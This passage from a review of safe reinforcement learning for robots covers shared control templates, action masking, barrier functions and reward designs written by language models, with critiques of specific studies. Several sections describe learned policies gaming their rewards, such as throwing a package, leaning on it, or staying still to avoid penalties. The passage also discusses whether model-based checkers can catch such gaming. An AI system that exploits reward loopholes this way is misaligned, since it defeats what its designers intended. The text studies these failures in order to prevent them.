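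A robot could learn from earlier mistakes, although the third step assumes that it has to make its own. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) deals with limits that are hard to write as formulas, such as not spilling the contents of a bag. Existing methods block dangerous actions using a classifier trained on observations that someone has labelled as failures. A classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" gives little warning until the last moment, because it rates a state just short of a spill the same as one far from it. In one example, a filter based on such a classifier prevented spills but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. Someone still has to collect the failures, but can use a harmless substitute such as dry rice.

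Replacing the penalty with a constrained MDP does not solve this problem. Liu and colleagues note that these methods aim for a safe policy by the end of training and often break the limits before then. Even a policy that meets a limit can exceed it in individual episodes, because the limit usually applies to an average.

A simpler solution is to remove the hazard during practice, as Li, Vasile and Belta did by taking away the toaster. Pouring ping-pong balls instead of hot tea works for the same reason. But the hazard can't be removed when it is part of the task, as the mug is in pouring.

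### A hand-written reward for pouring

Padalkar and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), based their pouring study on this argument. They compared a policy that had to learn the limits through its reward with one that could not break them. Both policies used the same thermos and mug, and an attempt ended at once if the arm hit the mug or the table.

The hand-written reward, outlined earlier, has five terms:

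| Term | When it applies | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | at every step | 15 per metre closer to the mug |
| Closeness | within 4 cm of the mug | 0.2 per step |
| Unwanted rotation | more than 4 cm away | −0.25 per radian about any axis |
| Tilt | within 4 cm | 5 per radian about the pouring axis, −0.25 per radian about the others |
| Success | both balls in the mug | 200 |

Tilting the thermos by one radian (about 57 degrees) on the way to the mug subtracts 0.25 points, which the robot regains by moving 1.7 cm closer. The direct penalty for the mistake that causes spills is therefore very small. The robot also loses the 200 points for success, but with a discount factor of 0.95, a success 100 steps away is worth only 1.2 points.

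The tilt terms also contain a loophole. A robot could tilt the thermos slightly within 4 cm, back away, turn it upright and return. Each round trip would earn 4.75 points per radian, because tilting forward earns 5 and tilting back outside that range loses only 0.25. The study does not report a robot doing this, and the 200 points for pouring make repeating the cycle a poor strategy.

### A template made for people

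The alternative, Shared Control Templates, came from research on helping disabled people control robot arms. Quere and colleagues introduced the templates in *Shared Control Templates for Assistive Robotics* (2020) and tested them on three everyday activities. One of DLR's assistive robots is a wheelchair with a robot arm that a person can control using electrical signals from their muscles. These signals let the person control about three numbers at once, but positioning and turning a bottle takes six. A template sets the rest using the designer's knowledge of the task.

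The pouring template has three phases:

| Phase | What the three numbers control | Limits | Transition distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translational | the thermos's position | upright, above the table | from thermos to mug |
| Tilt, from 30 cm away | the thermos's position | above the table, with the tilt angle set by the distance to the mug | from thermos to mug |
| Pour | two set the tilt, one moves the thermos up or down | no sideways movement, limited tilt, above the table and mug | the tilt angle |

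The second column describes the input mapping, which converts the three numbers into a hand movement. The limits are called active constraints. The transition distance measures progress through the phase, and the template changes phase when it crosses a threshold. The template is a finite-state machine, like a reward machine, but its state determines how the robot can move.

Padalkar and colleagues replaced the person with a policy. At each step, the policy outputs three numbers, which the input mapping converts into a movement. The software calculates where this movement would put the thermos. If that position breaks a limit, the software replaces it with the nearest permitted position before the arm moves. For example, if the movement would lower the thermos 3 cm when it is 2 cm above its lowest permitted height, the arm lowers it 2 cm.

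The transition distance also provides a dense reward without further design work. The robot gets 20 points for each unit this distance shrinks, minus the sum of the squares of its three outputs. It gets another 20 for success and loses 20 for a collision. The policy still has to learn which path to take, how fast to move, and when and how far to tip the thermos.

### What the template changed

The simulated experiments used a KUKA arm and ten training runs for each learner. Padalkar later repeated them for his thesis with some changes, using both the original learning algorithm, SAC, and a related one called TQC. The table shows roughly how many episodes each learner needed:

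| Learner | First version, SAC | Repeat, SAC | Repeat, TQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, no template | not learned in 1,250 | not learned in 1,400 | not learned in 1,400 |
| Hand-written dense reward, no template | 600 | 1,200 | 700 |
| Template and sparse reward | 600, but some runs failed | 600 | 1,000 |
| Template and its own dense reward | 250 | 250 | 250 |

In the first version, the learner with the hand-written reward spilled and collided often during training. The two learners with the template had no collisions and few spills. The template doesn't prevent every spill, because the policy can still tip the thermos badly in the last phase.

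The team then trained DLR's seven-jointed SARA arm from scratch, using the template and its dense reward. Over five training runs, the arm took an average of 65 episodes to succeed reliably, or 16 minutes of movement, not counting ball resets. Padalkar reports no spills or collisions on the real arm. The real arm needed fewer episodes than the simulated one, but the thesis gives different settings for the two, including the discount factor, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

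### Was the comparison fair?

The comparison favours the template partly because the policy without one had to choose six numbers at every step instead of three. Reducing the number of choices is part of the method, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the speed came from the limits and how much from the smaller search. Padalkar and colleagues could have separated these effects by testing a policy with three outputs and penalties in place of limits.

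Second, the formula for the hand-written reward printed in the 2023 paper has no collision penalty. The formula may be incomplete, because the paper also lists a collision penalty as part of the conventional reward in all three phases. If the formula is right, the only learner that had a dense reward and could collide was also the only one without a collision penalty. Its collisions would then be weak evidence about how robots learn from penalties.

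The repeat experiments are a better test. According to the formulas in the thesis, every learner loses 10 points for a collision, and all policies use networks of the same size. With SAC and the hand-written reward, the arm still collided in 20 percent of episodes in the median run. At that rate, 1,200 episodes would include about 240 collisions. A larger penalty might have reduced this number, but the result supports the claim that a robot may break a limit many times while learning it from a penalty.

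When TQC was used without a template, the rates of spills and collisions were only 2 to 5 percent. Padalkar explains that in many of these runs the robot had learned not to move at all, which avoided the penalty but left the task undone.

The repeat also weakens the claim that templates always speed up learning. With TQC, the template with a sparse reward took longer than the hand-written dense reward without a template. The absence of collisions is better supported, because it follows from the design as long as the software has the correct position of every object. On the real arm, the mug stayed in a fixed position that was stored in the software beforehand. If someone had moved the mug without updating the software, the template would have kept the thermos away from the mug's old position.

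Padalkar and colleagues argue that writing a dense reward can take as much effort as writing the limits explicitly. That is plausible for their reward, which already needed phases, distances and the correct tilting axis. But they reused an existing template and did not measure how long either design took. In his thesis, Padalkar acknowledges that a new template can be cumbersome to design and often takes several attempts.

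Padalkar and colleagues also say their method suits tasks that use objects with known constraints, and is less suitable for juggling, catching a ball in a cup, or walking. A designer knows that a full bottle should stay upright, but could not easily list the permitted movements for each phase of a juggling trick.

### When the robot has to touch something

In pouring, the robot can avoid contact, but in assembly it has to press parts together without pressing too hard. In one task from Padalkar's thesis, the SARA arm pushes a clamp with five pegs into holes in a table. The template has one phase, which fixes the clamp's orientation and keeps its position inside a box 0.8 cm wide, 0.8 cm deep and 10 cm high.

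The arm learned to insert the clamp in about 70 episodes, or 17 minutes. The box prevented collisions with other objects but could not limit the force on the pegs, so Padalkar added a force penalty to the reward. Without the penalty, the arm still learned to insert the clamp, but it pressed much harder. As it continued to explore, it sometimes pressed so hard that insertion failed again.

*SHaRe-RL* (2025) limits the contact force directly, using a controller that adjusts how far the robot gives way along each axis when it meets resistance. This provably bounds the force during exploration. With occasional human corrections and a sparse reward, the robot learned an industrial insertion task with a tolerance of less than a millimetre. Training took up to three hours on the real robot, much longer than the clamp took, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.

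### Limits around a demonstration

A template has to describe every phase of the task, which is difficult for a complicated assembly. The second method in Padalkar's thesis gets most of this information from demonstrations and leaves the designer to add a few simple limits. It works in four steps:

1. A person guides the arm through the task by hand several times.
2. Software calculates the average path and how much the demonstrations differ at each moment.
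3. The policy proposes changes to the average path. The software allows large changes where the demonstrations differed a lot and small ones where they were nearly the same.
4. The software adjusts the result to keep it within the designer's limits, which must be linear, like the flat sides of a box.

Padalkar first tested this on a simulated point that had to pass through a narrow gap. The nine demonstrations were almost identical in the gap, so the point explored very little there. It never hit the walls, although nobody had specified them as limits. With a more conventional method, which added equally large random changes everywhere, the point often hit the walls or got stuck. Adding hand-written safety filters to that method stopped the point from hitting the walls, but it still got stuck.

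Close agreement between demonstrations is only a rough sign of danger, because a person may repeat the same path out of habit. Demonstrations also contain no information about hazards that appear later. In the same test, Padalkar placed an obstacle on the average path after recording the demonstrations, so the robot had to learn about it from a reward that penalized coming within 4 cm of it.

The main test was to plug in a BNC connector, a round electrical plug that locks with a twist. Padalkar used five demonstrations and limited the hand to 2 mm of movement on either side of the aligned position. Copying the demonstrations was not enough, because small errors in position changed how the parts touched. With reinforcement learning, the real SARA arm learned to insert and lock the connector in about 45 episodes, and the contact forces fell as it practised.

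Padalkar presents simpler rewards as an advantage of his methods, since a reward needs no penalty for breaking limits that the robot cannot break. The connector reward still deducts 50 points when the arm detects a collision. The 2 mm limits apply only to sideways movement, so the robot could still jam the plug or push it too hard. The designer also had to choose the limits by hand.

A robot can stay within its position limits and still damage itself by shaking. Most learning algorithms explore by adding fresh random noise at each step, which makes the arm shake. Padalkar's third method includes the arm's last ten measured positions when it calculates the next part of the path, so each new movement continues smoothly from the previous one. This reduced jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by orders of magnitude during the first ten episodes.

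The smooth version learned to insert the connector in 44 episodes, compared with 42 for the earlier version. Once it had learned the task, it was slightly worse at reducing contact force because it could not change direction as quickly when the plug met resistance.

### Action masking

Templates and demonstrations apply to particular tasks. More general methods can also stop unsafe actions from reaching the motors, but each requires some knowledge before training starts.

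With action masking, the policy can choose only from actions known to be safe in the current state. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares masking with two ways of correcting an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it. Replacement substitutes a safe action, sometimes a random one, and projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the policy chose.

Suppose a cart can accelerate at anything from −2 to 2 m/s², but near a wall only values from −2 to 0.5 are safe. If the policy chooses 1, projection changes it to 0.5. Masking can instead shrink the policy's whole range to fit the safe one, as the survey proposes, so that every choice is safe, including a random one. With linear rescaling, a choice of 1 becomes −0.125, and the cart brakes slightly.

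The difficult part is finding the safe actions. A cart that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s and 2.25 m to stop from 3 m/s. If it is moving at 3 m/s and the wall is 1 m away, no action is safe. The mask therefore has to keep the cart from reaching that speed so close to the wall, which requires a model of how the cart moves.

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) tests three forms of continuous masking, including on simulated quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors. In the quadrotor tests, the mask allows only actions that keep the drone within a set of states it can always stay inside by choosing the right actions.

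When an engineer knows which actions to forbid, masking them is a strong alternative to penalizing them. Padalkar and colleagues cite an analysis by Huang and Ontañón that found masking scales better than penalizing invalid actions. Corsi and colleagues' rule programs already identify the blocked actions at every step, so they could have served as a mask for the Turtlebot.

### Control barrier functions

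A control barrier function, like the one that protected the cooking robots, lets each step use up at most a fixed share of the remaining safety margin. The robot can therefore approach the limit but never cross it, provided a model correctly predicts the effect of each action. The engineer has to supply both the barrier function and the model.

A filter based on a barrier function can keep even an untrained policy safe, but the policy may come to depend on it. If the filter corrects every dangerous action, training does little to stop the policy from proposing them. The robot then needs the filter permanently, along with the computing power and accurate sensing to run it.

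Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tried to train a humanoid that would no longer need its filter. In simulation, the filter corrects each unsafe action before the robot carries it out. The reward also includes a safety term based on the action the policy proposed, so the policy can be penalized for proposing to walk into an obstacle even though the robot doesn't do it. This is an exception to the argument that a robot must break a limit to learn it from a penalty, but it works only because the engineer has already defined the limit in the filter.

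The team trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. The real robot did both without a filter, under commands that would have made ordinary policies fail. For a simplified robot that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, the team proved that a filter designed for continuous time still works in a simulator that advances in small steps, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. The proof does not cover the trained humanoid after the filter was removed, so the evidence for its safety comes from the tests.

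### Moving along the constraint manifold

Another approach is to change what the policy's outputs mean, so that every output is safe. Liu and colleagues call their version ATACOM. Suppose a robot's hand must not go beyond x = 1 m. The software adds a second number, the slack μ, which is the distance still available, so that

x + μ = 1, with μ never below zero.

On a graph of x against μ, the permitted states form a line, and moving along it only exchanges distance travelled for distance remaining. With many joints and limits, the line becomes a curved surface with more dimensions, called the constraint manifold. At each step, the software calculates which directions are tangent to the surface at the robot's current position, and the policy chooses a combination of them.

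Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), in which the developers explain their method, compares it to moving on a sphere. A point whose velocity is always tangent to the sphere stays on its surface. A real controller, however, moves in short straight steps, so each step ends slightly off the surface. On a sphere with a 1 m radius, a 1 cm step ends 0.05 mm outside it. These errors accumulate, so the software adds a correction that pulls the robot back. Shorter steps make the violations smaller but don't eliminate them.

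The method needs a model of how the robot moves and a formula for each limit, but not a safe policy to start from or a backup action for emergencies. The formulas must be differentiable, meaning that they change smoothly enough for the software to calculate their slopes. Padalkar and colleagues consider this a serious restriction, which their templates avoid. Liu and colleagues reply that a neural network can approximate most of the limits a robot needs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) does this for complicated shapes, using learned functions that estimate the distance to an obstacle or a person, so errors in the estimate make the protection less accurate.

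Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM on air hockey, in which a robot arm has to hit a puck quickly without striking the table. Earlier work had trained the policy in simulation and left it unchanged on the real arm, but in their 2024 study the policy continued to learn on the real arm. They also proved that violations stay bounded if disturbances stay within some bound. This guarantee is weaker than one of no violations, but more realistic for hardware with imperfect motors and sensors. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops the method further, in simulated air hockey and quadrotor flight.

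The developers also acknowledge that staying safe at each step does not guarantee safety later. They give the example of an animal that avoids each predator as it approaches, until several of them trap it together. Similarly, a robot that keeps a safe distance from each person in a crowded corridor could end up surrounded, with no safe direction left to move.

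## Rewards and task structure supplied by language models and demonstrations

In most of the methods so far, an engineer must write the weights, limits, machines or formulas. Much of the task knowledge they express also exists in text and video. A language model can list the steps of making tea because many people have described them, and a video of someone folding a shirt shows the order of the folds. If software could turn these sources into training signals, engineers might not need to write rewards by hand.

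Some systems that use language models or demonstrations produce a scalar reward, which can express no more than a hand-written one and is no safer to learn from. Others produce task structure, such as a reward machine, a map of the objects in a scene or a test for success.

### Searching for reward code

Much of this work builds on *Eureka* (2023), in which a language model writes reward functions as computer code. A person supplies a description of the task, the simulator's code and a fitness function, which scores how well a trained policy does the task. The system then runs a loop:

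1. The language model writes several candidate reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each one in simulation and scores it with the fitness function.
3. It adds the best candidate to the model's prompt, along with its score and statistics about the separate reward terms.
4. The model uses this feedback to write new candidates.

After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the highest-scoring reward function it has found. It needs several rounds because the model's first attempt may fail to run or may train a poor policy.

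The loop in *Eureka* automates the trial and error that engineers otherwise do by hand, but a person still has to define success through a fitness function. The generated reward helps the robot learn the task that this function defines. If the function checks only whether a package has arrived, a robot that throws the package to its destination scores as well as one that pushes it there.

### Watching how the robot does the task

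Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. With a reward from their version of Eureka, the humanoid delivered the package by throwing it.

The Reward Design Agent uses a vision-language model (GPT-5), which takes both images and text as input. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes candidate rewards with terms for each subtask. After policies are trained on these rewards, the model uses images from three attempts by each policy to score every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and gives a reason for each score. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average score, and the model revises the subtasks and reward code to fix the failures it found.

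In one round, the humanoid pushed the package by leaning on it with its torso. The model gave the hand-contact subtask a score of 0.5, then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the package by the contact score of the worse-placed hand. The humanoid delivered the package reliably within the first two rounds, but its alignment score rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the whole search.

The alignment score measures how closely the robot follows the instruction. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated videos of each policy from 1 to 5, and the team rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Each task received 60 ratings: four for each of five videos from each of three training runs. The success rate, by contrast, comes from each benchmark's own test of whether the robot reached the goal. The table gives the averages:

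| Source of the reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hand-written dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sparse reward | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On the humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent produced policies that followed the instructions more closely than Eureka's but succeeded less often. Lee and colleagues present alignment rather than success as their main contribution.

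The basketball task, one of the four humanoid tasks, casts doubt on the alignment scores. The Reward Design Agent's policies had a perfect score of 1.00 on this task but a success rate of zero. GPT-4.1 was instructed to give the top rating only to videos in which the robot achieves every goal, so it apparently gave that rating to videos in which the robot never scored a basket. Without this task, the average alignment scores are 0.60 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.46 for Eureka, which narrows the gap from 0.23 to 0.14.

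Lee and colleagues explain that the language model's reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it. Human designers made a similar mistake with Popov's robot arm, which held on to its brick as a result.

The revised package reward also has a flaw like the one behind Popov's flipped brick. It scores "contact" by each hand's distance from the centre of the package's rear face, without checking whether the hand touches anything. By the published formula, a hand hovering 5 cm behind the centre scores about 0.77, while a palm flat against the package but 15 cm to one side scores only 0.46. A later round might reveal a robot exploiting this, but only if the model detected the gap between hand and package in the images.

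Even so, adding the visual feedback raised the average alignment score from 0.35 to 0.82 in a test on the package task and a charger-plugging task. The search takes a lot of computing because every candidate needs its own training run. A humanoid task took 240 to 360 hours on a graphics card, and a tabletop task took 20 to 40. Cutting the number of candidates per round from eight to one reduced the success rate on the package and charger tasks from 1.00 to 0.20.

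### Writing the reward only once

*Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated rounds. In its system, ARCHIE, a person describes the task and what counts as success or failure. GPT-4 then writes the shaping terms and the code that tests for success and failure.

A fixed formula, not the language model, sets the reward for success. The reward is ten times the maximum number of steps, T, multiplied by either the sum of the positive shaping terms at the moment of success or 1, whichever is larger. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of b points per step for holding a part, and the bonus is at least as high at the moment of success. Holding the part then earns at most bT points, while success earns at least 10bT. Ignoring discounting, the robot does better by attempting the task than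 by just holding the part if it succeeds more than 10 percent of the time. For Popov's arm, the threshold was between 26 and 53 percent.

The formula protects against badly balanced weights but makes a wrong success test more harmful, because the largest reward then goes to the wrong behaviour. In simulation, policies trained with ARCHIE's rewards had high success rates on most of ten manipulation tasks, and Turcato and colleagues demonstrated some of these policies on a real two-armed robot.

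### Learning a measure of progress from video

Generated reward code usually reads exact positions from a simulator. This approach is difficult to use when a real robot folds a T-shirt, because no short list of numbers describes a crumpled shirt. An alternative is to train a model to estimate from video how much of the task is complete, and use that estimate as a reward.

The simplest training label for such a model is elapsed time, so that a frame halfway through a demonstration counts as 50 percent progress. This works for short tasks of fixed length but not for folding, because some shirts take much longer to flatten than others. Suppose one person flattens a shirt in 7.5 seconds, another takes 120 seconds, and both then fold it in 30 seconds. The shirt is flat 20 percent of the way through the first video and 80 percent of the way through the second. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025)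 found that elapsed time gave equally flat shirts labels anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so a model trained on these labels gets contradictory labels for the same image.

Chen and colleagues had people mark where each stage begins and ends in the videos. They then calculated the average share of the total time that each stage takes. If ᾱₖ is the average share for stage k, and τ is the fraction of that stage completed so far, the progress label is

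y = ᾱ₁ + … + ᾱₖ₋₁ + ᾱₖτ.

In the example, flattening takes 20 percent of one video and 80 percent of the other, an average of 50 percent. A flat shirt therefore gets a label of 0.5 in both videos, and a shirt halfway through folding gets 0.75. Within a stage, the label still depends on elapsed time, so it keeps rising if the person pauses.

The SARM model estimates progress in two steps. One network predicts the current stage from a sequence of images and the robot's joint positions. A second network uses this prediction to estimate progress within the stage. Training also included some sequences played backwards, to teach the model that progress can be lost. Without them, the model overestimated progress in failed attempts.

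The team tested SARM on 36 real attempts at folding, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM classified 35 correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND, an earlier model that uses elapsed time. The gap was much smaller on a dish-unloading task, where SARM classified 30 out of 36 correctly and ReWiND 28.

They then used the progress estimates to choose which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations a robot should imitate. Segments where the estimate rose strongly got full weight, and segments where it fell got none. The table shows how often the resulting policies folded a shirt:

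| Demonstrations used | Shirt starts flat | Shirt starts crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, weighted equally | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only those under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND's estimates | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All, weighted by SARM's estimates | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

With only 12 trials per entry, chance could explain part of the lead over ReWiND, but the improvement over equal weighting is too large to be due to chance. Because the robot was imitating people rather than searching for behaviour that would raise its score, it had little opportunity to exploit errors in the estimates. The team also tried SARM as a reward for reinforcement learning, but only on a simulated pick-and-place task.

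SARM still depends on people to define the stages and mark them in hundreds of videos. The team also excluded demonstrations with serious mistakes, such as hitting the table hard, from the model's training data. Without such examples to learn from, the model might give a robot full credit for a neatly folded shirt even if the robot hit the table while folding it.

More general reward models are meant to avoid this annotation for each new task. Lee and colleagues cite RoboReward, a 2026 project that fine-tunes a vision-language model for the purpose. They argue that large reward models take a lot of computation to run across thousands of parallel simulations and are hard to correct when they are wrong. The difficulty of correcting them matters because such models do make mistakes. Robometer, for example, could not reliably detect when a robot had acted on the wrong object.

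### Reward machines written by a foundation model

A language model can also write the stages of a task as explicit rules. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to write reward machines. From a description and an image of the task, GPT-4o writes the machine's states and transitions, the code for its labelling function and a short instruction for each state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model, or a person in its place, then criticises the result, and the first model revises it over several rounds.

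The policy receives the current instruction as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar instructions have similar numbers, so a robot that has learned to fetch a blue key in one task can reuse the skill in another. In a grid world, a policy trained on two tasks solved a third that combined familiar steps, without further training. A policy learning ten tasks at once needed both the machine's rewards and the instructions to do well. Camacho and colleagues had found a similar result with blocks.

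For robot arms, Creus Castanver and colleagues used five tasks from the Meta-World benchmark: fitting a nut on a peg, moving a puck between bins, moving a puck to a target, putting a puck on a shelf, and pushing a box with a stick. In most of them, the generated machine led to higher success rates than a sparse reward alone, which gives almost no guidance. They report these results only as learning curves. They did not compare the machines with Meta-World's own dense rewards, so the experiment does not show whether the machines match an engineer's work.

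The Meta-World machines also needed human help because, with the original reward values, robots got stuck in behaviors such as grasping an object without moving it to its target. A person rescaled the rewards for some events but left the events unchanged. The foundation model had therefore identified suitable steps but given them the wrong values, and human designers also find these values hard to set.

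Creus Castanver and colleagues sketch a proof that their machines preserve the best policy for the original task, assuming that no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and that the final reward exceeds everything the robot can earn beforehand. These conditions prevent the robot from accumulating reward by repeating a loop, but they do not always preserve the best policy. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 point and entering a side room for the first time is worth 0.1. A direct route reaches the goal 95 percent of the time, while a route through the side room reaches it 90 percent of the time. The direct route is better for the original task, but its average reward is 0.95, while the side-room route averages 1.0 with the bonus. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem.

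### A map of the scene as an input

Task knowledge can also be added to the policy's inputs without changing the reward. In *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm a knowledge graph of the scene. Each node represents an object, with its position and size, and the links record relations such as "behind", "on" and "under". A neural network compresses the graph into 32 numbers, which the policy receives along with a small image from the arm's wrist camera. The reward is still a weighted sum, with a penalty for collisions.

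| Task | Success with camera only | Success with camera and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 71% | 87% |
| Pick up a cube and place it | 55% | 76% |
| Open a drawer | 50% | 72% |
| Pick up a cube hidden behind a wall | 4% | 58% |
| Move an obstacle, then pick and place the cube behind it | 2% | 63% |

The gains are largest when the cube is hidden, because the camera image then does not show where the cube is. No change to the reward could supply that information. The packing robot similarly lacked information it needed, because it could not see which colour it had packed first.

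The experiment does not show that the robot needs a graph, because the team did not test whether the cube's coordinates or a memory of earlier images would have worked as well. They also corrected the graphs using the simulator's exact record of objects and their positions, which a real robot would not have. When they added errors to the positions, sizes and angles in the graph, success at opening the drawer fell from 72 to 61 percent, still above the 50 percent achieved with the camera alone.

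### Success detectors for real robots

In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, manage most of the training process on real two-armed robots. For each task, the agents first use human feedback to build a success detector, a routine that resets the scene, and a set of safety limits. The system then keeps these parts unchanged while the agents improve the policy without human help.

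The reward is sparse. For inserting a pin into a 4 mm hole, it is 1 if the pin is fully in and stays there, and 0 otherwise. A detector checks this using camera images, the height of the robot's hand, and an estimate of the force on the hand. In a zip tie task, the detector checks from two camera angles whether the strap passes through the head, because one angle can be misleading.

The reset routine makes this reward easier to learn from by placing the robot at the start of the hardest part of the task, for example with the pin already above the hole. The coding agents write a program that sets up these starting points, whereas Popov and colleagues needed a trained controller or a demonstrator.

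The safety limits are separate from the success detector. The robot has to stay within a region that is large enough for the task, and leaving it ends the attempt as a failure. As with constraints as terminations, the robot can still cross the boundary once per attempt. By contrast, the motor controller caps the gripper's force directly, so a badly aligned part makes the robot stall instead of breaking something.

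Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99 percent on several tasks, including pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. With eight robots working in parallel, the agents reached a near-perfect rate on pin insertion in about 40 minutes, compared with more than an hour and a half for one robot. A success means completing the task within eight tries, so 99 percent is not the chance of success on the first try. A robot with a 44 percent chance of success on each of eight independent tries would also reach 99 percent overall. The tries in the study are not independent, because the robot can respond to its previous failure, and the team counts this ability to recover as part of the skill.

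### Do the errors just move to the model?

An engineer who uses a generated reward no longer chooses the weights but has to trust a model that may have misunderstood the task. The model's mistakes may also be harder to notice, because nobody has thought through each line of code. How serious this is depends on how well each system checks what the model produces:

| Study | What the model produces | How the study checks it |
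|---|---|---|
| *Eureka* | reward code | trains policies and scores them with a fitness function supplied by a person |
| Lee and colleagues | subtasks and reward code | one model reviews images during the search, and another rates the final videos |
| Turcato and colleagues | reward code and success tests | trains policies in simulation, with no automatic revision |
| Chen and colleagues | progress estimates | compares them with unseen demonstrations and 36 real attempts |
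| Creus Castanver and colleagues | reward machines and detectors | a critic model reviews them, and a person sometimes steps in |
| Narendra and colleagues | a map of the scene | corrects it with the simulator's exact data and tests the effect of added errors |
| Xiao and colleagues | success detectors | tests them on separate recordings labelled as successes or failures |

When one model checks another, both may make the same mistake. To reduce this risk, Lee and colleagues used different models to design rewards and to give the final ratings, but the perfect alignment scores in basketball show that it remains. Creus Castanver and colleagues generated 1,000 reward machines for grid-world tasks and had another language model judge whether they were correct. Larger models produced more machines that passed, but the judge could have missed some errors.

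The labelled recordings in *ENPIRE* are a more independent check. A person supplies a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast the detector has to be. The coding agent can study the detector's mistakes but cannot train on the test recordings or change the scoring. An engineer cannot test a reward weight this way, because no recording shows the correct weight.

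The recordings still contain only the failures that someone thought to include or happened to capture. During training, the robot may find a new kind of failure that the detector counts as a success, and the agents would then keep optimizing the policy toward it. Checking a sample of the robot's later reported successes by eye would help catch this.

Structure also makes some mistakes easier for people to find. For one grid-world task, the generated reward machine had no transition for a robot that picked up a key and then dropped it. A person noticed the gap and described it in plain language, and the model added the missing transition. This kind of correction depends on someone reading the machine, and nobody corrected any of the 1,000 machines that the other model evaluated.

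If a person never stated their wishes, no check can show that a model has guessed them correctly. The humanoid was told to maintain contact with the package and push it to the goal, which it arguably did when it leaned on the package with its torso. The vision-language model added the requirement to use both hands. That was a sensible guess, and important if leaning might crush the package, but someone who only wanted the package delivered could have stopped the search after the second round.
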